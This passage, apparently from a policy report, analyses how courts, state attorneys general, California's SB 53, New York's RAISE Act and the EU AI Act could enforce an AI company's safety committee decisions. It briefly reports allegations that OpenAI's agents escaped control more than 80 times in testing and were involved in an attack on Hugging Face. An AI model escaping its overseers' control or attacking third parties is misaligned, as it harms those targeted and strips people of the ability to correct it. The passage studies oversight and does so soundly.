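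The memorandum sets no fine for a breach. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which could presumably order OpenAI to keep its promises, and the attorney general keeps his ordinary powers over charities. Fried and Reiter think that both attorneys general could intervene if the Foundation kept directors who acted against the mission, or if the SSC neglected its job. They reason that the two officials' agreement not to object was conditional, so a breach would let them block the new structure. That threat was strongest before the restructuring closed. Reversing the restructuring now would mean unwinding the shareholdings of Microsoft, other investors and employees, and a judge would probably prefer a milder remedy.

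If the SSC blocked a model and the operating company released it anyway, the Foundation could sue its subsidiary for breach of contract, but the Foundation's board would normally have to authorise the lawsuit. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, counts 11 people on that board, all but two of whom (Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano) also sit on the operating company's board. Those nine would be deciding whether to sue a company they help to run. If they refused, Kolter could take the matter to the attorneys general, and enforcement of the committee's veto would depend on whether those officials acted.

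The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. It has no clause on amendments, but two parties can normally change an agreement by mutual consent, and nothing in it requires a judge's approval or a public hearing. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Jesse Fried as saying it wouldn't surprise him if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should its structure make a stock market listing difficult, and that Altman seems "quite effective at getting what he wants". Fried is speculating about a future negotiation. Both attorneys general are elected, so OpenAI might be asking someone who had no part in the original deal.

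Some critics think the terms were worth little from the start. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. That overlooks the nonprofit directors' attempt to do so in November 2023, though their failure arguably supports his view. He also made the comment before Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Kolter said nobody had pushed back, so the delays are evidence that the committee does some work, but not that it could win a dispute.

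### Who is allowed to sue

Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. Someone who can prove that an AI company has betrayed its mission still can't sue over it without standing.

For a Delaware nonprofit, the attorney general represents the people the charity is meant to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice notes that for OpenAI, this means "all of humanity". Members of the public therefore can't normally sue over how the Foundation serves its mission. If everyone could, a charity with a very broad purpose might face constant lawsuits.

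A PBC's directors have no legal duty to the public either. Under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, the company's stated public purpose doesn't by itself give outsiders any rights against the directors. Only stockholders can sue over how the directors balance profit, purpose and the interests of the people affected, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, a holding worth $2 million is enough when that is less than 2%.

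For OpenAI, which is unlisted, 2% of the $852 billion valuation reported in 2026 is about $17 billion. Anthropic was in a similar position until it listed. At the opening price of $111.50, about 17,940 shares are worth $2 million, so many funds and some wealthy individuals can now bring a lawsuit that previously only Anthropic's largest investors, or groups of them, could bring.

A plaintiff who challenged a balancing decision would probably lose. Fried and Reiter explain that such a decision stands if the directors were informed and had no personal stake in it, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. OpenAI's charter also protects its directors from paying damages over balancing decisions unless they have a conflict of interest, so a plaintiff could spend millions on lawyers to win, at best, a court order.

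The same rule protects directors who stop a model. An investor who lost money because of a halt would need the same minimum stake to sue and would face the same test. OpenAI's directors have even more protection, because its charter requires them to consider only the mission on safety and security issues and to ignore stockholders' financial interests. Delaware law therefore does little to help outsiders force a reluctant board to act, but it leaves boards considerable freedom to halt a model even when investors lose money.

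### What the verdict in *Musk v. Altman* decided

Elon Musk had a better claim to standing than most outsiders because he had donated about $44 million to OpenAI between 2016 and 2020. He accused its leaders of breaking the terms of his donations. In May 2025, before the trial, the judge dismissed his claim for breach of fiduciary duty (the duty of directors to act loyally and carefully) but let his claims of fraud and unjust enrichment continue. Musk later asked the court to direct any damages to OpenAI's charity and to remove Altman from the board.

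On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued after the legal deadline for his claims. The verdict therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises or abandoned its mission. An appeal would have to overturn the finding about timing before any court could decide that question.

This isn't encouraging for anyone hoping to enforce a mission in court. Musk could afford any lawyer he liked, yet his federal lawsuit took 21 months to reach a verdict, which didn't resolve the main issue. California's attorney general had declined to join the lawsuit. But it did produce testimony under oath, which is the source of much of what the public knows about the five days in 2023 and of Kolter's account of the two delays.

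### How a state can make a company follow its own safety rules

A published safety policy is usually just a promise that the company can break or rewrite. California's SB 53 requires large AI companies to write and publish a safety framework, including how they make decisions about catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using an extremely large amount of computing power. New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach.

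| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
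| Employees who report problems | Specific protection for safety staff | The state's general whistleblower law |

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits starting in 2028. Attorneys general in the other two states depend largely on incident reports, published documents and employees to learn that a company has broken its rules. An auditor who reviewed the release records each year might find a violation that nobody had reported.

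California protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or a superior about a violation of the law, or about a catastrophic risk that puts the public in specific and substantial danger. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. This gives the board information that doesn't depend on what the chief executive chooses to tell it, although a quarterly report could come too late if a model is due for release within a week.

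SB 53 is only as strict as the framework a company publishes. Not For Private Gain warns that OpenAI could face penalties under the law for breaking its Frontier Governance Framework, but also finds that document weaker than the older Preparedness Framework. The newer framework mostly covers models released outside the company, and it omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger until safeguards are ready. Because the newer framework relies on the older rules for release decisions, a prosecutor could argue that those rules are binding too, though this would be harder to argue about training.

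### If a company releases a model its committee had blocked

A hypothetical AI company in California has $20 billion in yearly revenue. In its published framework, the company promises not to release a high-risk model without approval from its board's safety committee. On a Monday in March 2027, the committee refuses to approve a model, and on Thursday the chief executive releases it anyway. The model brings in $10 million a day. The company tells reporters that it followed its framework.

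A member of the safety team reports this to California's attorney general, who sues under SB 53. The release broke the framework and the statement to reporters was false, and the law prohibits both. If the court treats these as two violations, the maximum penalty is $2 million, or about five hours of the model's sales. New York could add up to $1 million for a first violation.

Customers can keep using the model during this process. SB 53 provides for penalties but has no procedure for withdrawing a model. The attorney general would have to ask for an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) under a different law, such as California's ban on unfair business practices. The committee's decision would be valuable evidence because it would show that the company's own experts had judged the release unsafe.

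If management had the authority to change the framework, the chief executive could also have avoided most of the penalty by deleting the committee's approval right on Wednesday and releasing the model the next day. SB 53 gives a company 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and explain the change, so the company could have waited until April to tell the public. A board can prevent this by reserving changes to the framework for itself.

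The example doesn't fit OpenAI's actual documents well. Its 2025 release rules leave the final decision to the chief executive, while the SSC's approval right comes from the memorandum and a separate contract. If OpenAI released a model that the SSC had blocked, it might not violate its published framework. California would then have a stronger case under the memorandum than under SB 53, though only SB 53 provides for a fine.

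### Outsiders who can order a halt

California's attorney general is already asking a court to control how OpenAI develops its models. On 16 November 2026, he sued the Foundation and the operating company over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Its title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not the 2025 memorandum or SB 53. Those older laws let a judge order changes as well as impose penalties, so the court could conceivably forbid certain tests until OpenAI has safer facilities for them.

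OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab had found. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he also pointed to a technical report OpenAI had published and an independent report it had commissioned. No court has tested the allegations yet.

A few days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to make them pause AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian trade news report. The nonprofits asked for far more than Bonta did and will probably find it harder to establish standing. A state can sue to protect the public, but a private group usually has to show that the defendant harmed it or its members.

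The European Commission, which enforces EU law, has the clearest power to order a halt. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, the kind that can do many different tasks. A case could go like this:

1. The Commission asks the provider (the company that supplies the model) for documents and information.
2. If these aren't enough, it tests the model itself or appoints independent experts, and can require access to the model and its source code.
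3. It can discuss possible safeguards with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers legally binding.
4. If serious concerns remain, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the EU market.
5. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For the imaginary company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 60 days of the model's sales. A company could reasonably treat California's $2 million as a cost of doing business, but probably not $600 million.

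The Commission's order to withdraw a model would apply only in the EU, so customers elsewhere could keep using the model. The order also wouldn't directly stop a training run at an American data centre. The Commission makes its own judgment about the risk and has no duty to back a company's safety committee, so European law would not help a committee that had blocked a model the Commission considered acceptable.

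### Promises without legal force

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball calls it a "self-regulatory safety framework" in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Each company is to have internal controls, a board committee to oversee them and an outside auditor. The accord has no legal force, so the government can't fine a company just for ignoring it.

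If the auditors work like financial auditors, they will report to the board committee. That could help a committee that otherwise hears only from management. But an auditor can't stop a model, and the accord doesn't give the committee any power over management that the company's own documents withhold.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company and examine its models. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators' main advantage is that they could see a worrying test result before a release instead of reading about it months later.

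The evaluators would still be employees of outside organisations, with no authority over the company's engineers. An evaluator who found a serious problem would have to persuade management, the board or a regulator to act on it. The companies could strengthen the promise by contract, for example by letting evaluators report directly to the safety committee and publish their findings without permission, or by agreeing to wait for the evaluators' report before a release. Without such terms, a company could send the evaluators home if it disliked their findings.

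Voluntary promises can still acquire some legal force by accident. California's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's assurances that it tested its models under strict control, which the state calls misleading. A company that advertised its outside auditor and then kept the auditor away from the riskiest work could face a similar claim. Now that Anthropic is listed, investors could also sue it if it misleads them. These legal risks give companies a reason to keep their public promises, though they may also make companies more careful about what they promise.

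### Objections to relying on outsiders

Outside enforcement is slow. Bonta sued about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and a judgment could take years. By then OpenAI will probably have replaced every model involved. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order within days if the state shows that serious harm is likely. The 21 days' notice gives California time to act before OpenAI changes its structure. But courts are too slow for the initial halt and more useful for later questions, such as whether management may restart work while the board objects.

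Enforcement also depends on politics. Fried and Reiter doubt that attorneys general have the will, the means or the political influence to police OpenAI. California has a lot of money at stake. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that AI-related companies in the state had attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. It said this had helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The 2025 memorandum begins with several paragraphs about jobs and taxes, and commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in California. In December 2025, Trump ordered the US Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

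California sued anyway, which counts against the most cynical version of this objection. Delaware also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, a year after approving the restructuring (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). The Federal Trade Commission, a national consumer protection agency, is looking into several AI companies too. These enforcers answer to different voters and governments, so a company would find it hard to win all of them over. But they acted after an attack that made headlines around the world. An attorney general might be much less eager to take on a large local employer over a committee vote the public had never heard about.

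The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders know too little. The memorandum entitles California's attorney general to meet senior managers every quarter and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. But his office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The state learned that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it says the company refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI itself learned of the Hugging Face attack only days later, so even full cooperation wouldn't have warned the state in time.

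Protected employees, auditors and the Commission's right to test models should all help, but judges will still lack expertise in AI. A judge asked to halt a dangerous model has to decide how dangerous it is, probably after hearing experts who disagree. Upholding a safety committee's veto is easier, because the main questions are whether the committee had the right to block the release and whether it did so. A clear contract and a signed resolution could answer both quickly. A company that wanted outsiders to be able to protect its committee could therefore publish the committee's powers, record its decisions in writing and give somebody other than the board's majority the right to go to court.
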